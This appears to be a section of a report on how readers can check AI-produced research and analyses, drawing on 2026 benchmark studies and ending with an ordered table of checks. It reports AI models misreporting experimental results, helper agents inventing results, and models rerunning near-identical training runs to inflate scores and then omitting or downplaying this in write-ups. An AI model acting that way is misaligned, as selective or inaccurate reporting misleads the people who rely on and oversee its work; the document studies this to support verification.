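A reader who can't follow every step of an analysis may prefer to review the model's plan and let the model do the rest. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, November 2026) provides evidence on how far an approved plan can be trusted. It has 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. In each task, a model gets a laboratory's notes and data up to some date, designs further experiments within a budget, and writes a report. A second model acts as the laboratory and returns readings from the laboratory's records or from programs fitted to them. A third model scores the report against what the real laboratory later found. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45 out of 100.

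Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a plan before each run. Wan and Zhu checked whether the plan contained the key decisions an expert would make, and how many of the available marks the run then earned on each decision.

| What the plan contained | Share of the marks earned in the run |
|---|---|
| The decision in full | 87% |
| Only the general principle | 66% |
| No mention of the decision | 62% |

A good plan is therefore a favourable sign, though some of the difference may arise because decisions that are easy to foresee are also easy to carry out. Opus also often made the right decision during the experiments without having planned it (last row), so rejecting every incomplete plan would throw away a lot of good work.

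Opus lost marks on 11 decisions that its plans had stated in full, so a reviewer who saw only the plans would have approved all of them. It failed to run the planned experiment in only two cases. In the other nine, it ran the experiment and then misread the results (five cases) or misreported them (four). In one task, it regrew a cell line twice to check its growth, got two low readings, and still called the line normal. In another, on dating ancient bones, it ran the right tests, but its report recommended checking a bone of known age every few batches when every batch needed the check.

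Eleven cases is a small sample, and three of them come from a single task, but they are enough to show that approving a plan doesn't certify the result. The reviewer has approved only the choice of method, so the data may still be misread and the report may still contain errors. To catch those mistakes, someone has to compare the readings with the conclusions one at a time, which is usually much less work than repeating the experiments.

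### When the execution is good and the judgement is poor

Checking the readings may not be enough, because the experiments themselves may be unable to answer the question. Wan and Zhu classified the 16 runs in which Opus scored zero on tasks that needed experiments. In four, Opus misread or misreported the results. The other 12 failed because of a poor decision about what to test, most often accepting an explanation without an experiment that could have ruled it out. In one of those 12, a sugar test on oyster tissue read about 30 percent low. Opus checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause, but never tested the one-microlitre transfer, which was delivering only about 70 percent of the sample.

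The clearest example of this is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026), which gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the model had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus time on specialised processors. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

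The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or falsified results. Helper agents invented or misstated results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. Yet the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

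One question was how to detect when new data differ too much from the data that a predictive model started with. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In this report's terms, it is a selection error. A handful of failed attempts can't support a claim about every possible signal. Recomputing the paper's numbers would not have exposed the mistake.

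In its own final review, the agent noted that six hand-designed statistics could not establish the general claim. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers many times and usually responded to serious criticism by adding caveats rather than running a better experiment. A reader of an analysis with a long list of limitations should therefore check whether any of them defeats the main conclusion.

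The study covers only two questions. The reviewers had already answered them in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on a rerun of one question. Both models are now behind the leading ones, but the oyster test suggests that newer models still make this kind of error.

### Results that look better in the write-up

Kirgis and colleagues found honest reports of weak research, but *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes write-ups that made weak research look better. For the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent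 after accounting for slower training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets chance produce a good score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 points above its true level. Transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. The write-ups also described the new techniques in detail without making clear that they did little or drew on earlier work.

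Unlike with the reporting errors described so far, every statement in these write-ups could be true while the whole account misled. Rederiving the result from the written steps wouldn't help, because the steps don't show how many attempts the model made. The reader needs the full log, including the discarded runs, and should rerun the chosen method several times and average the results.

Such records are often unavailable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found released code for 83 percent of them, but released random seeds or execution traces, which are needed to reproduce a run, for only 38 percent.

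When the records do exist, papers often fail to match them. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents write follow-up papers to recent scientific work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) explains that the benchmark's integrity check covers, among other things, whether every reported value traces to a recorded output and whether the described method matches the code. The check is strict, since one failure is enough to fail a paper, and only 21 of 135 papers passed. Claude Opus 5.5 met about 90 percent of the individual criteria but passed in full on only 4 of 15 papers. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15, but it also did the grading.

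### What a machine-checked proof replaces

For mathematical claims, the reader can sometimes skip the diagnosis, because a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, can check whether each inference in a proof follows from the rules of a formal logic. Ding and colleagues describe proof assistants as sound and deterministic, meaning that they accept only valid proofs and give the same result every time they check the same proof.

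If a proof checker accepts a proof, the proof is valid however the model found it, because the checker has tested every step that the conclusion depends on. The model might have used a general method, copied a similar proof, or made a thousand guesses of which the last one worked. But the check covers only that one statement, so it doesn't show that the model has a method for proving others.

The checker also can't tell whether the formal statement captures the question that someone meant to ask. Both of these are easy to prove:

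for every d greater than 0, 2d ÷ (d/60 + d/40) = 48

(60 + 40) ÷ 2 = 50

If a model defines a car's "average speed" as the mean of its two speeds, a proof checker will accept a proof that the average speed is 50, because it doesn't check the definition against the car's actual trip. The selection error is now in the definition instead of the calculation, so checking the inferences won't find it.

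Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. In standard logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a theorem that assumes the impossible accuracy, precision and recall figures from the FaultyScience question could "prove" any F1 score. The checker also can't verify facts about the world. It can confirm that the formula for the stirred tank follows from the balance equation, but not that the real tank is well mixed.

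The reader of a machine-checked result should spend their time on the statement rather than the proof. That means reading every definition and assumption, confirming that the assumptions can all hold at once, and checking that the proof doesn't rely on extra unproved claims. It also helps to test the definitions on a case with a known answer, where likely wrong definitions would give a different one. A trip at a constant 60 km/h won't do, because both definitions of average speed give 60.

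### An order of checks

Most analyses mix calculation with judgement about the world, and no proof assistant can certify the whole analysis. Language models can check some of what a proof assistant can't. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well models find errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30 percent of the errors. In July 2026 the best model found 99 percent when each paper contained a single error. The price of finding half the errors fell about ninetyfold in a year.

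That makes an automatic check well worth using, but the best result applies to errors from a fixed catalogue. Detection got worse when a paper contained several errors, and the models' confidence scores were too unreliable to show when a person could skip the review. Results from one field also may not carry over to another. In the engineering study, the model judges missed most misstated rules that appeared beside correct numbers.

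When an analysis has serious consequences, it makes sense to check the question and the inputs first, since every later check depends on them being right. The reader should then check that the method's conditions hold before checking the arithmetic, because there is no point in recomputing a formula that doesn't apply. If a check fails, the reader should fix the fault before going on.

| Check | Cost | Blind spot |
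|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the question and every input with the original documents | Minutes to hours of careful reading | Errors in the documents themselves |
| 2. Derive the final answer again from the last steps, and compare each conclusion with the reading behind it | Usually minutes | Faults earlier in the analysis, and attempts the model left out |
| 3. Name the method, list its conditions and confirm each one | A specialist's time, often the largest expense | Conditions that the specialist doesn't know or takes for granted |
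| 4. Recompute the numbers with a program | Little, once someone has written the steps as code | A wrong formula, which the program will evaluate exactly |
| 5. Have a different model look for errors | Little money, plus time to examine false alarms | Several errors at once, and mistakes that the two models share |
| 6. Repeat the analysis in new conversations, with some of the details changed | Several times the cost of the first run | Stable errors that affect every version |
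| 7. Reach the result by an unrelated method, or test it against a measurement | Possibly as much as the original analysis | Assumptions and inputs that both routes share |
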